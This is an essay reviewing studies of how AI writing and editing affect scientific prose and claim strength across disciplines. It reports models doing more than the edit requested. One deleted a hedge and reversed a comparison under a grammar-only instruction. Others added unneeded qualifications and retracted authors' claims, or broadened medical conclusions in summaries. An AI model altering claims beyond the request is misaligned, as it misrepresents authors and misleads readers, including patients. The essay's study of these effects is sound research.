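None of this mathematics shows that people who write alike will judge evidence alike. The most direct argument for that link is in Bietti and Bangerter's (2026) *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing undermine...?*, which contends that writing is a form of thinking because it forces scientists to organize their evidence and make their assumptions explicit. For example, a researcher may discover while drafting a discussion section that the conclusion doesn't follow from the results, but may never find out if a model writes the draft. Bietti and Bangerter accept the use of AI for editing and translation if the scientist still does the reasoning, so their argument applies much more to drafting than to polishing.

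Some experiments suggest that AI suggestions can change what people think. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) describes one in which researchers gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favored one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and what they later said they believed.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens, using 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People often read the assistant's suggestions before working out their own ideas, then built on what they had read. Topics from the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essays, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly. The writers nevertheless felt fully in control.

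These writers were giving opinions about social media, using an older model set up to take sides. Scientists can check a suggestion against data, and a model asked only to polish has fewer chances to introduce ideas. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people saw an AI suggestion before writing. Their texts became more like the suggestion in wording, structure and sentiment, but the increase in similarity of meaning was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

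Sourati and colleagues add that models usually explain their answers step by step, and that users may come to see this as the correct way to reason. Schools and books also spread common ways of thinking, but people have to adapt those to their own problems, whereas a model supplies finished reasoning. This is plausible, but most of the evidence they cite concerns either the models' own answers or short creative tasks, and they acknowledge that long-term studies of users are lacking. One such study could randomly assign researchers to write with or without AI for several years and regularly have them review papers containing planted flaws. If both groups kept catching the same flaws even as their prose became more similar, the argument that shared wording changes standards would fail.

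Wording could also stop conveying a standard that authors still hold. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) cites Hyland's argument that AI reproduces the formal markers of academic interaction without any intent to communicate. A reader can take "may" as a sign of the author's doubt only if the author chose the word or at least agreed with it. If a model added it because discussion sections usually contain it, the reader learns nothing from it about the evidence.

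Good prose may likewise become a poorer guide to quality. Bietti and Bangerter warn that AI can hide weaknesses such as conclusions that do not match the methods. In *The sophist in the server*, Colangelo and Galli (2026) describe asking a model to explain a biological puzzle and then to argue the opposite, which it did just as fluently. Referees who mistake fluency for support might accept weaker evidence. But according to signaling theory, which Bietti and Bangerter draw on, people learn to ignore a signal that has lost its value. Referees might then pay less attention to prose and more to data, which could raise standards.

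### Changes that do not depend on wording

AI could make standards converge even if no scientist used it to write. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, consider AI used to digest the literature, stand in for human participants, analyze data and review papers. They warn of two "monocultures", by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

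In a *monoculture of knowing*, one way of asking questions and deciding when something is understood displaces the others. This comes very close to a loss of distinct epistemic norms. An example from before language models is the growth of online studies in the social sciences, when questionnaires displaced measurements of behavior because they were easier to run online. AI tools could similarly lead researchers to favor questions they can answer with numbers over those that need close attention to context.

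In a *monoculture of knowers*, scientists treat AI as a neutral observer and let it replace people with different training and experience. The only views left are then those of its developers and those reflected in its training data. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett adds that if many fields rely on the same AI system, an error in it can affect them all.

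Scientists might not notice either change. They could assume that the hypotheses AI can test are the only ones worth testing, or that AI has no standpoint. Messeri and Crockett describe risks but do not measure effects. If fields that adopted AI heavily kept as varied a mix of methods as similar fields that did not, the case that AI produces a monoculture of knowing would be much weaker.

The political scientist Henry Farrell puts more weight on career incentives. In the Programmable Mutter post *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, he argues that when one kind of paper gets through peer review, other researchers copy the whole package of methods, data, presentation and rhetoric. The package becomes a genre, and models are very good at reproducing genres. Farrell compares the models to Yugoslav folk singers, who varied traditional tales by recombining familiar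 formulas.

Farrell's main example is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents different questions or scenarios and compare the answers. Such studies make it easy to tell a causal story and became very common in political science. Farrell thinks many add little to knowledge, but accepts that colleagues may reasonably disagree and that science needs some shared genres.

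The argument holds even if models can be original, as long as researchers under pressure to publish ask for the kind of paper that worked before. But many similar papers might make editors demand something new, or researchers might use the time they save for riskier projects. Farrell does not consider the outcome inevitable and compares AI to Autotune, which probably made pop music blander on average but also let some musicians do strange and interesting things.

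The survey experiments also show that standards can shape the form of papers, rather than the other way round. Farrell explains that economists became more demanding about causal evidence, political scientists followed, and papers without a good causal story became much harder to publish. Survey experiments then spread, without any help from AI, because they met the new demand.

### Standards that editing leaves alone

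Much of what enforces a field's standards lies outside the prose. Editing cannot add a control group, register a trial before it began or turn a signal of three standard deviations into one of five. Students learn many standards by working in the lab or from a supervisor's objections. If a model changed a particle physicist's "evidence for" to "observation of", colleagues would probably notice at once, because the statistical significance reported in the same paper would be too low for that claim.

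The protection is weaker in fields that express much of their standard of evidence through wording. If a model deletes "probably" from a historian's account of why mortality fell, the paper has no error bar to expose the change, and only a reader who knows the sources is likely to object. If AI editing erodes standards, it should therefore do so earlier in history and other interpretive fields than in particle physics. Peer review also offers less protection if referees let the same models judge claims for them.

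Conventions such as citation rates were also converging long before AI, so further convergence would be neither new nor proof that standards had merged. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Schulz and colleagues argue that working with a model is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator. A coauthor or copy editor can also impose a personal style and overstate a claim. Sourati and colleagues would answer that the difference is scale, because a few models now write for hundreds of millions of people, while no copy editor has ever worked for every field at once.

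Some convergence would be welcome. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. A doctor comparing studies from several specialties would benefit if "associated with" and "reduces" meant the same thing in all of them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) reports a pilot study in which readers found passages from language-technology papers easier to understand after a model had revised them, although the models used a less varied vocabulary. Readers also found the revised passages more exciting, which is less reassuring because excitement may lead them to overrate the evidence.

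## Whether models can write in the manner of a given field

AI help would make fields more alike only if models wrote in much the same way in every field. Hyland counted 18.0 hedges per 1,000 words in applied linguistics and 8.2 in mechanical engineering. If a model used two-thirds more hedges than human authors in every field, it would produce about 30 and 14, so the gap would grow from 10 to 16 and the ratio would stay the same. If it instead used 30 hedges per 1,000 words in every field, the difference between the fields would vanish. A test in applied linguistics alone would give the same result in both cases, 30 hedges against 18. Distinguishing the two cases requires a study of at least two disciplines, and most published comparisons cover one.

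### Measuring how a text is written

In linguistics, a *register* is a variety of language suited to a particular situation, such as a textbook, phone call or journal article. To compare registers, the linguist Douglas Biber developed *multidimensional analysis* in 1988. A program first counts 67 features in each text, most of them grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and contractions. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then finds groups of features that tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts. Biber reduced the 67 features to six dimensions and named each after what its features seem to do. One runs from narrative to non-narrative text, and another from "involved" text, which is interactive like conversation, to "informational" text.

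To place a text on a dimension, the program calculates how many standard deviations each feature lies above or below its average. It then adds the scores for features at one end and subtracts the scores for those at the other. For example, contractions count toward the involved end and nouns toward the informational end. If a text has contractions at 1 standard deviation above average and nouns at 1.5 below, these two features contribute 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5 toward the involved end. Researchers can use these scores to check whether a model's texts land where human texts of the same kind do. The method describes style better than claim strength because each score combines many features, so a text could match human writing on all six dimensions and still state a weak result too firmly.

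Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Biber's dimensions to measure the style of text from 16 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took British texts from many genres and gave each model the first 500 words to continue. They also told the tuned models to keep the same manner and style. Human writers' style also shifts within a text, so the researchers used the difference between the two halves of each human text as a baseline.

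Most models shifted the texts in the same directions, for instance toward the informational end. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two human halves.

A shift that all the models share does not necessarily make different kinds of text more alike. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style changed a great deal, but by a similar amount in every type of text, which would leave the differences between types mostly intact. More worryingly, some continuations from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 bunched together at nearly the same scores, around −30 on the involved–informational dimension, even though the original texts had been spread out.

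Academic prose may be less affected by this than other writing. Between the completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5, fiction shifted on the first two dimensions, while academic and press texts stayed relatively stable. A chat model's default style is already informational, so it probably changes academic text less. But the corpus puts all academic writing in one category, so this stability doesn't show whether a model can keep the styles of physics and sociology distinct.

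### Biology and history

*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (*Applied Corpus Linguistics*, 2026) compares biology and history, using 200 texts from journal articles and textbooks, half by people and half by ChatGPT. The analysis produced three dimensions of variation. The first separates dense, specialized information from non-technical synthesis, and the second concerns defining and evaluating new concepts. The third is author-centered stance, which comes closest to the hedging and self-reference that Hyland counted.

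ChatGPT largely reproduced the human patterns in journal articles, though the paper calls its success in matching the distinctions between registers only "moderate". It did worse with textbooks, especially in biology, where its excerpts often had the dense, technical style of a journal article instead of simplifying the material for students as human authors do.

The result for articles is the best available evidence against the premise that models write the same way in every field, since researchers state their claims to one another in articles. The textbook result is a different kind of failure. ChatGPT made two genres of biology writing less distinct, which doesn't necessarily make biology writing more like history writing. If human-written biology textbooks are already denser than history textbooks, making them even denser would widen the gap between the two fields.

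I would not lean too heavily on either result.

An even split would leave only 25 human texts for each combination of discipline and genre. Biology and history are also very different fields, and a model that can distinguish them might still write too similarly for sociology and applied linguistics. "Moderate" success is compatible with some convergence. For example, ChatGPT might make biology articles denser than history articles, but by a smaller margin than human authors do.

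### Comparisons within one discipline

*Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) compared 100 articles published in two linguistics journals between 2020 and 2024 with 100 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. Pham does not report which version of ChatGPT was used. The prompt told the model it was a researcher in linguistics and asked for a 5,000-word article in APA style for a peer-reviewed journal. The generated articles averaged about 2,300 words.

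Jiang and Hyland studied student essays instead, in five papers. All five examine the same sample in different ways, as Hyland (2026) explains in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*. The sample consists of 145 essays by British students (78,060 words) and 145 by GPT-4 (72,819 words). The prompt asked GPT-4 for 16 persuasive essays of about 500 words each on a topic such as transport. The papers differ on the role the prompt gave the model. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) quotes it as "an expert in academic writing", while *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* gives it as "a competent university-student writer". The difference could matter, because an expert might well write less personally than a student.

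The table gives rates per 1,000 words. The engagement figures for the essays come from *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) and cover wording that addresses the reader, such as questions and an inclusive "we".

| | Linguists | ChatGPT articles | Students | GPT-4 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 2.05 | 3.43 | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Boosters | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.88 | 3.05 |
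| Attitude markers | 0.28 | 0.24 | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mentions | 0.21 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 0.08 |
| Engagement markers | 0.32 | 0.39 | 16.99 | 5.40 |

ChatGPT hedged more than the linguists but much less than the students. The tasks, prompts, human writers and counting methods all differed, so it is hard to say why the results differ. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which human texts also contained more expressions of certainty and doubt than generated ones, which makes Pham's result look like the exception.

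There are other reasons to doubt Pham's hedging figures. The human rate is about a ninth of the 18.0 that Hyland found in applied linguistics, and no study of the decline in hedging found a fall nearly that large, so the search probably missed most of the hedges. If it missed the same share in both sets of articles, the comparison might still hold, but a short word list would catch a larger share of the hedges in whichever set used more predictable ones. Pham also says ChatGPT rarely uses clarifications such as "for example" or pointers to other parts of the paper, yet in the published counts it uses both at about twice the human rate.

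The essay figures are more believable. GPT-4 used about a third as many hedges as the students and about a third as many boosters, so its ratio of hedges to boosters was similar, at 2.4 compared with 2.2 for the students. It commented less often on how certain or uncertain a claim was, but the figures don't show that it was less cautious.

Much of the gap in hedging also comes from the word "would", which accounts for 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges and only 18 of GPT-4's 543. Without it, the rates would be 13.6 per 1,000 words for the students and 7.2 for GPT-4, and the gap would shrink by more than half. The difference is probably partly due to when the texts were written. Some of the students were writing about the Channel Tunnel before it was finished, and about what would happen if Britain joined the single market. GPT-4 wrote about three decades later, when the answers were known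 and there was less need for "would".

The students are a poor stand-in for a scientific field. They hedged more than authors in any of the eight disciplines Hyland studied, while GPT-4 hedged less than authors in all eight. Jiang and Hyland suggest that the students may have overused hedges through inexperience.

Some differences are too large to explain this way. The students asked 134 questions and made 91 personal asides, while GPT-4 asked 6 questions and made no asides. *Dense and Disconnected*, from the same early period, compared ChatGPT's texts in two genres with novice and published academic writing. Jiang and Hyland quote its description of ChatGPT's texts as "dialogically closed". Other features differed less. *Metadiscursive nouns in academic argument* found that GPT-4 and the students used nouns that characterize a piece of the argument, such as "fact" or "possibility", about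 equally often, though they preferred different kinds. In *Rhetorical distinctions*, Jiang and Hyland (2025) report that GPT-4 put more emphasis on transitions and other signposts that make a text's structure clear.

If a model avoided a writing habit in every field, it would do the most damage in the fields that rely on that habit. If GPT-4 used as few questions in philosophy as in these essays, philosophy papers would become more like engineering papers, which hardly use questions. A model that never wrote "we" would change mathematics more than history. But neither study shows that a model's habits are the same in every field, because the essays belong to no discipline and Pham's articles all belong to one. Pham also acknowledges that a prompt asking for a more personal style might have produced self-mentions. ChatGPT also had less reason to write "we interviewed" or "we measured", because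 it had not done any research in these cases.

### How a generated introduction is built

A model could get a field's vocabulary and hedging right and still arrange every argument in the same way. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) tested this in applied linguistics. Four models wrote introductions for published papers, using a selection of what the authors knew, and a program divided the generated and original introductions into Swales's rhetorical moves. The models ordered these moves more rigidly than the human authors did, and all four were rigid in the same ways.

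When the models were given definitions of the moves, the structure of their introductions differed even more from that of human ones. A reader who knew Swales's scheme and had a summary of the patterns in the models' writing could tell generated introductions from human ones with 90% accuracy, and did better when the models had received the definitions. The models may have used the definitions as a checklist, although they only describe what introductions often do. If so, a researcher who pastes in a general guide to academic writing may get a more standard paper than one who gives no guidance.

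The program that identified the moves was itself a language model. Two people checked it on 32 introductions, but each labeled a different 16, so the check shows little about how often people would disagree over the same text. More importantly, rigid introductions in applied linguistics reduce variety within that field, but they would make fields more alike only if the models imposed a similar order elsewhere. The paper notes that the moves and their frequency vary between disciplines and even sub-disciplines, so its findings may not apply to other fields.

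### What nobody has tested on current models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so findings about them don't show how a model from late 2026 would write a history article. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* used newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, but it covers only statistics, just as the study of introductions covers only applied linguistics. None of this work compares several disciplines using the leading models of 2026.

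Milička and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not necessarily better at imitating human style, and davinci-002, the oldest base model they tested, did very well in English. Developers mostly train models to be useful assistants, and an assistant can become much better at mathematics or programming without getting better at imitating style. However, a model that follows instructions more reliably should also be better at writing like the articles in a particular journal when asked.

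A direct test would be to give current models the methods and results of recent papers from six or more fields, including neighbors such as sociology and applied linguistics, and have them write the rest. Some models would get no guidance on style, some would get the name of the field, and some would get a few of its articles to imitate. If the fields' averages differed as much as in the human papers even without guidance, the first step in the argument for convergence would be wrong. If the differences survived only when the models had articles to imitate, convergence would depend largely on how researchers use the models. Milička and colleagues observe that most users don't try out different models and prompts.

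## What AI editing does to style and to claims

A model that edits a draft starts from sentences that already follow the field's conventions. It can preserve those conventions by leaving the author's choices alone, even if it couldn't write like a historian or an engineer unaided. Experiments can test whether it does by comparing the claims in the edited version with those in the original.

### Rewriting and the variety of prose

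In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts. Nature Asia summarised this study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026.

The researchers first looked for a change in people's writing after ChatGPT's release. They collected 80,238 abstracts from computational linguistics and computer vision, 379,583 local news articles and 318,490 stories from Reddit, and scored them on five measures of complexity. Four concern vocabulary, such as the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its subject. They then calculated how much the scores varied among texts from the same month.

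This variance was already falling among the abstracts before ChatGPT's release. It fell almost three times as fast afterwards, though it did not drop suddenly at the release. The share of abstracts that a detector flagged as AI-written also helped to predict the variance over the following months (p = 0.036). The pattern was similar for the Reddit stories. News articles became more uniform as soon as ChatGPT came out, but the share flagged as AI-written did not predict the change.

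The timing fits an effect of AI, but other causes could produce the same trend. Some of the vocabulary measures depend on length, because longer texts repeat more of their words. The variance of those measures could therefore shrink if abstracts became more similar in length. Both sets of abstracts also come from computer science, so the trend can't show whether distant fields moved closer together.

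In a second study, the researchers had models rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. In one prompt they asked the models only to rephrase the text, and in another they asked for "the best syntax and grammar, and other revisions that are necessary". The table gives the change in the variance of complexity, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, grammar |
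|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −50% | −24% |

The paper's headline figure is a 21 to 50% fall in variance, but some results in its table are outside that range. Gemini Pro's grammar edits reduced the variance among abstracts by only 18%, and their 16% reduction among stories was not statistically significant. Llama 3's grammar edits probably made the abstracts more varied, though the increase was statistically significant in one test and not in another (p = 0.066). The same model made abstracts more uniform when given a different instruction.

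Variance also makes the effect look large because it squares distances. A 21% fall in variance means texts are about 11% closer to the average, and a 50% fall means they are about 29% closer.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites kept the original meaning. They base this on the automatic similarity score and on a check in which four of them compared 20 rewrites with the originals. All 20 were Reddit stories, so nobody checked whether the abstracts still made the same scientific claims.

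For the rest of the study, the researchers trained classifiers on original texts to predict personal traits, such as an author's age, personality or political party, then applied them to the rewrites. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and the errors were systematic. For example, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and younger authors for older ones.

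The lower accuracy does not by itself show that the authors' writing became more alike. If a model shifts every text in the same direction, a classifier trained on the originals will make more mistakes even if the texts differ from one another as much as before. Some of the losses in the study are also slight. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance, and the paper lists it among the associations that rewriting eliminated.

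### Essays written and edited with AI

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o mini, and about half of these relied on it heavily for the text. The heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to be neutral on the question than essays by people without AI. The heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. People who had access but used the model only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the group without AI.

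The 68.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to rely on it. People without firm opinions may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

For the editing test, the researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and then revised after experts commented on each draft. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revised the same original drafts with the same comments. The researchers measured the changes with software that represents the meaning of a text as a point in space. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in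 the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

In one case, a student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, told to revise for grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the student's comparison, changing a statement that the perks did not outweigh the cons into one that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which would be a reason to think America *was* ready.

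Yet the headline test did not isolate grammar editing, because the models also had the experts' comments, many of which concerned content. When they had only the essay and the grammar instruction, their revisions moved it about a third as far. The instruction for "minimal" edits told the model to "rewrite this essay" and keep to a similar word count, which is hardly a request for small changes. These results show that models change a lot in response to such requests, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary proofreading.

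### Tracking what happens to each claim

An edit that shifts a text's position in a space of meanings could make its claims stronger, weaker or merely different. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, instead tracked individual claims. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers that had appeared online before ChatGPT. The paragraphs explained what was new about the work, listed its contributions, analyzed results or discussed their implications. Twelve models rewrote each paragraph. The standard prompt asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review" and gave the model only the paragraph and a note on where it came from.

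Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each sentence of the rewrite with the original paragraph and flagged *ungrounded qualifications*. These are sentences that do one of the following without support in the original:

- say that the results do not show something, or tell readers how to interpret them
- raise a doubt or call for a further check
- limit a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming the settings

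The rate is the number of flagged sentences per 100 words:

rate = 100 × flagged sentences ÷ total words

A 200-word rewrite with one flagged sentence therefore scores 0.5. Limitations the authors stated themselves do not count. An "ungrounded" qualification is one that has no basis in the paragraph, though it may still be correct given the whole paper.

DeepSeek also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded whether each rewrite kept a claim, strengthened it, weakened it, limited it to the tested settings, retracted it or dropped it. Liao and colleagues count a claim as *softened* if the rewrite weakened or limited it, and as *retracted* if the rewrite said that the original claim was false or that the results did not establish it.

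The table compares nine of the twelve models. The first column of figures comes from a separate prompt that asked only for polishing, and the others come from the standard prompt.

| Model | Ungrounded qualifications, polishing | Ungrounded qualifications, revising for review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
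| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The authors' own paragraphs scored 0.04, and all twelve models stayed close to that when they only polished the text. When the models revised for peer review, almost every new OpenAI release added more qualifications than the one before. GPT-6 Astra added about one for every 100 words, and it retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyzed results. Other developers' models retracted almost nothing but still softened between 8 and 17% of claims.

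### Which requests make a model cautious

Liao and colleagues next gave six of the models the same paragraphs with different instructions. Asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, leading GPT-6 Astra to retract 9.5% of claims. It retracted only 0.8% when asked to maximize the paper's chances of acceptance.

GPT-6 Astra added qualifications even when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. When asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, it added about 80% as many as when it revised for peer review. Asking it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants cut the figure to about half, but it still softened 31% of claims.

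Polishing was safer, but it still softened between 3 and 11% of claims, depending on the model and the wording of the request. The softening and retraction rates leave out claims that a rewrite made stronger, so a low rate does not mean that polishing left the strength of claims unchanged.

After three rounds of polishing, the paragraphs had no more ungrounded qualifications than the originals. But GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra retracted between 11 and 25% of the authors' claims after a single round in which the model criticized a paragraph as a peer reviewer and then revised it to meet its own criticisms. Where the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", a revision said that they did not claim this. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2% under the same procedure. By the third round of self-criticism, the paragraphs were two to three times as long as the originals.

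The models could have become cautious because a single paragraph does not contain all the evidence. To test this, Liao and colleagues also had them write paragraphs from a sheet listing the paper's methods and every reported result, including unfavorable ones. The differences between models shrank, but GPT-6 Astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph.

### Whether the caution is justified

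A retraction is an improvement if the authors had claimed too much, so two doctoral students checked 58 claims against the full papers. DeepSeek had marked 46 of the claims as retracted, and the other 12 came from the same paragraphs. GPT-6 Astra had produced all the rewrites in response to the prompt about reviewers' concerns, but the students did not know which model or prompt had been used.

Both students thought the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and they disagreed or gave other verdicts on the rest. All 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper were warranted. They agreed on only 18 outright retractions, and considered 13 of them warranted and 1 unnecessary.

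GPT-6 Astra's retractions thus look more like corrections than damage. In one case, the paper had attributed a result to input length without separating length from other properties of the data. The model withdrew the explanation, and both students approved. In another case, the change was unnecessary. The paper had said that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more than others do, and readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirmed this, but the model wrote that the degree of simplification remained unproven.

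The students were less impressed by the qualifications that models added. Of 60 such sentences from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The redundant sentences were true but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already hedged the claim.

DeepSeek found 46 retractions where the students agreed on 18, so the exact retraction rates are doubtful. The check also included few claims that the model had merely softened, although softening was far more common than retraction. The students were computer scientists judging computer science papers. Eight of the 18 agreed retractions concerned explanations of a result rather than the result itself. If GPT-6 Astra treated history papers the same way, it might withdraw interpretations that are central to historians' work. Nobody has tested this, but it is a plausible way for a model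 to impose one field's standard of evidence on another.

Readers also found the more cautious rewrites harder to read. Four other doctoral students read GPT-6 Astra's rewrites of 20 paragraphs, some polished and some revised to address reviewers' concerns. On a seven-point scale, they rated the polished versions 5.75 for ease of reading and the revised ones 5.05. The authors' apparent certainty fell from 4.35 out of 5 in the polished versions to 3.38 in the revised ones. The extra qualifications did not hide the main point, since the students still answered every comprehension question correctly. Unlike the students, AI reviewers preferred the more cautious rewrites and gave them higher scores. Four people are too few to say much about readers in general.

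### Summaries that claim too much

Models can also make claims broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts or articles the models had summarized. They called a conclusion *generalized* if it had any of three features:

- It was a *generic*, a statement about a whole category of people or things with no "many" or "75%" to limit it, such as "parental warmth is protective".
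- It used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the sample that the researchers studied.
- It recommended an action, such as a treatment or policy.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20% contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how often the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, after a plain request and after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

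| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy backfired with every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this explanation.

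They recommend Claude because none of its three versions differed significantly from the originals, but this overstates the contrast with ChatGPT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40% of its summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41%, though only ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the originals was statistically significant.

Experts summarizing the same research were more careful. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. Press officers might have done worse than these experts, since they have more reason to exaggerate.

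The changes could matter to patients. One trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the doses and the 26 weeks. In another abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes. ChatGPT-4o changed this to a claim that every healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which is the step from association to cause that Rudkin warns about. Many of the broader summaries still contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests".

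The overall rates have two limitations. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had drawn the broader conclusions, not whether the evidence justified them. Their measure also depends heavily on tense. For the four oldest models, the number of summaries that overgeneralized exactly equals the number that changed from past to present tense, whatever the prompt. Readers who consider the present tense normal in a summary of a paper will find these figures less alarming.

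### Signs of convergence between journals

Tense also matters because leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results, which keeps a claim tied to the patients in the study. This convention seems to express a norm about how far one trial can support a general conclusion. Half of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used came from medical journals, and half came from general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. Subtracting their medical counts from their totals shows how summarizing changed the difference between the two groups. The figures are the shares of texts with a generalized conclusion after the plain request.

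| Text | General science | Medicine | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 88% | 20% | 68 |
| Claude 2 summaries | 86% | 19% | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries | 88% | 34% | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo summaries | 91% | 50% | 41 |
| Llama 2 70B summaries | 83% | 51% | 32 |

Three of the four models made the two groups more alike, almost entirely because the medical summaries lost their restrictions, while Claude 2 left the difference unchanged. The science abstracts had little room to rise above 88%, but that does not explain the whole change, since the gap also narrows when measured in odds instead of percentages.

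This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to showing that AI erases a difference between fields. Its evidence is limited because general science journals cover many disciplines, the models date from 2023, and a summary for a reader does not alter the published paper. The effect would reach the literature if researchers had models write their abstracts or relied on such summaries when describing earlier work.

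No one seems to have repeated the summary test with the leading models of late 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how people and models interpret scientific conclusions. Models rated the conclusions, including generics, higher than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human participants did not. A model that rates generics as more credible than scientists do might well overuse them in summaries, but the study did not measure whether newer models still broaden the claims they summarize.

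### Why the changes go in opposite directions

In the two main studies of claims, models were too bold in one and too cautious in the other. The task probably accounts for much of this difference. The studies used different texts and mostly different models, but both tested GPT-4o. When summarizing medical texts, it raised the share with a generalized conclusion from 20% to 65%. When revising computer science paragraphs for peer review, it softened 15% of the claims and retracted almost none.

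A summary has to leave things out, and doses, durations and sample descriptions are easy to cut. A revision for reviewers doesn't have to be as short, and adding a qualification is an easy way to answer a possible objection. The imagined reader may also matter. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training favor confident, widely applicable ones. A prompt that mentions peer review calls instead for an answer that a critic would find hard to fault.

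Prompting for accuracy can make a model's conclusions broader or narrower. Most of the summarizers drew broader conclusions when told to avoid inaccuracies, but GPT-6 Astra drew narrower ones when asked for scientific accuracy. The choice of model matters too, since Claude models stayed comparatively close to the original in both studies. Liao and colleagues could not tell which part of training made OpenAI's newer models so defensive.

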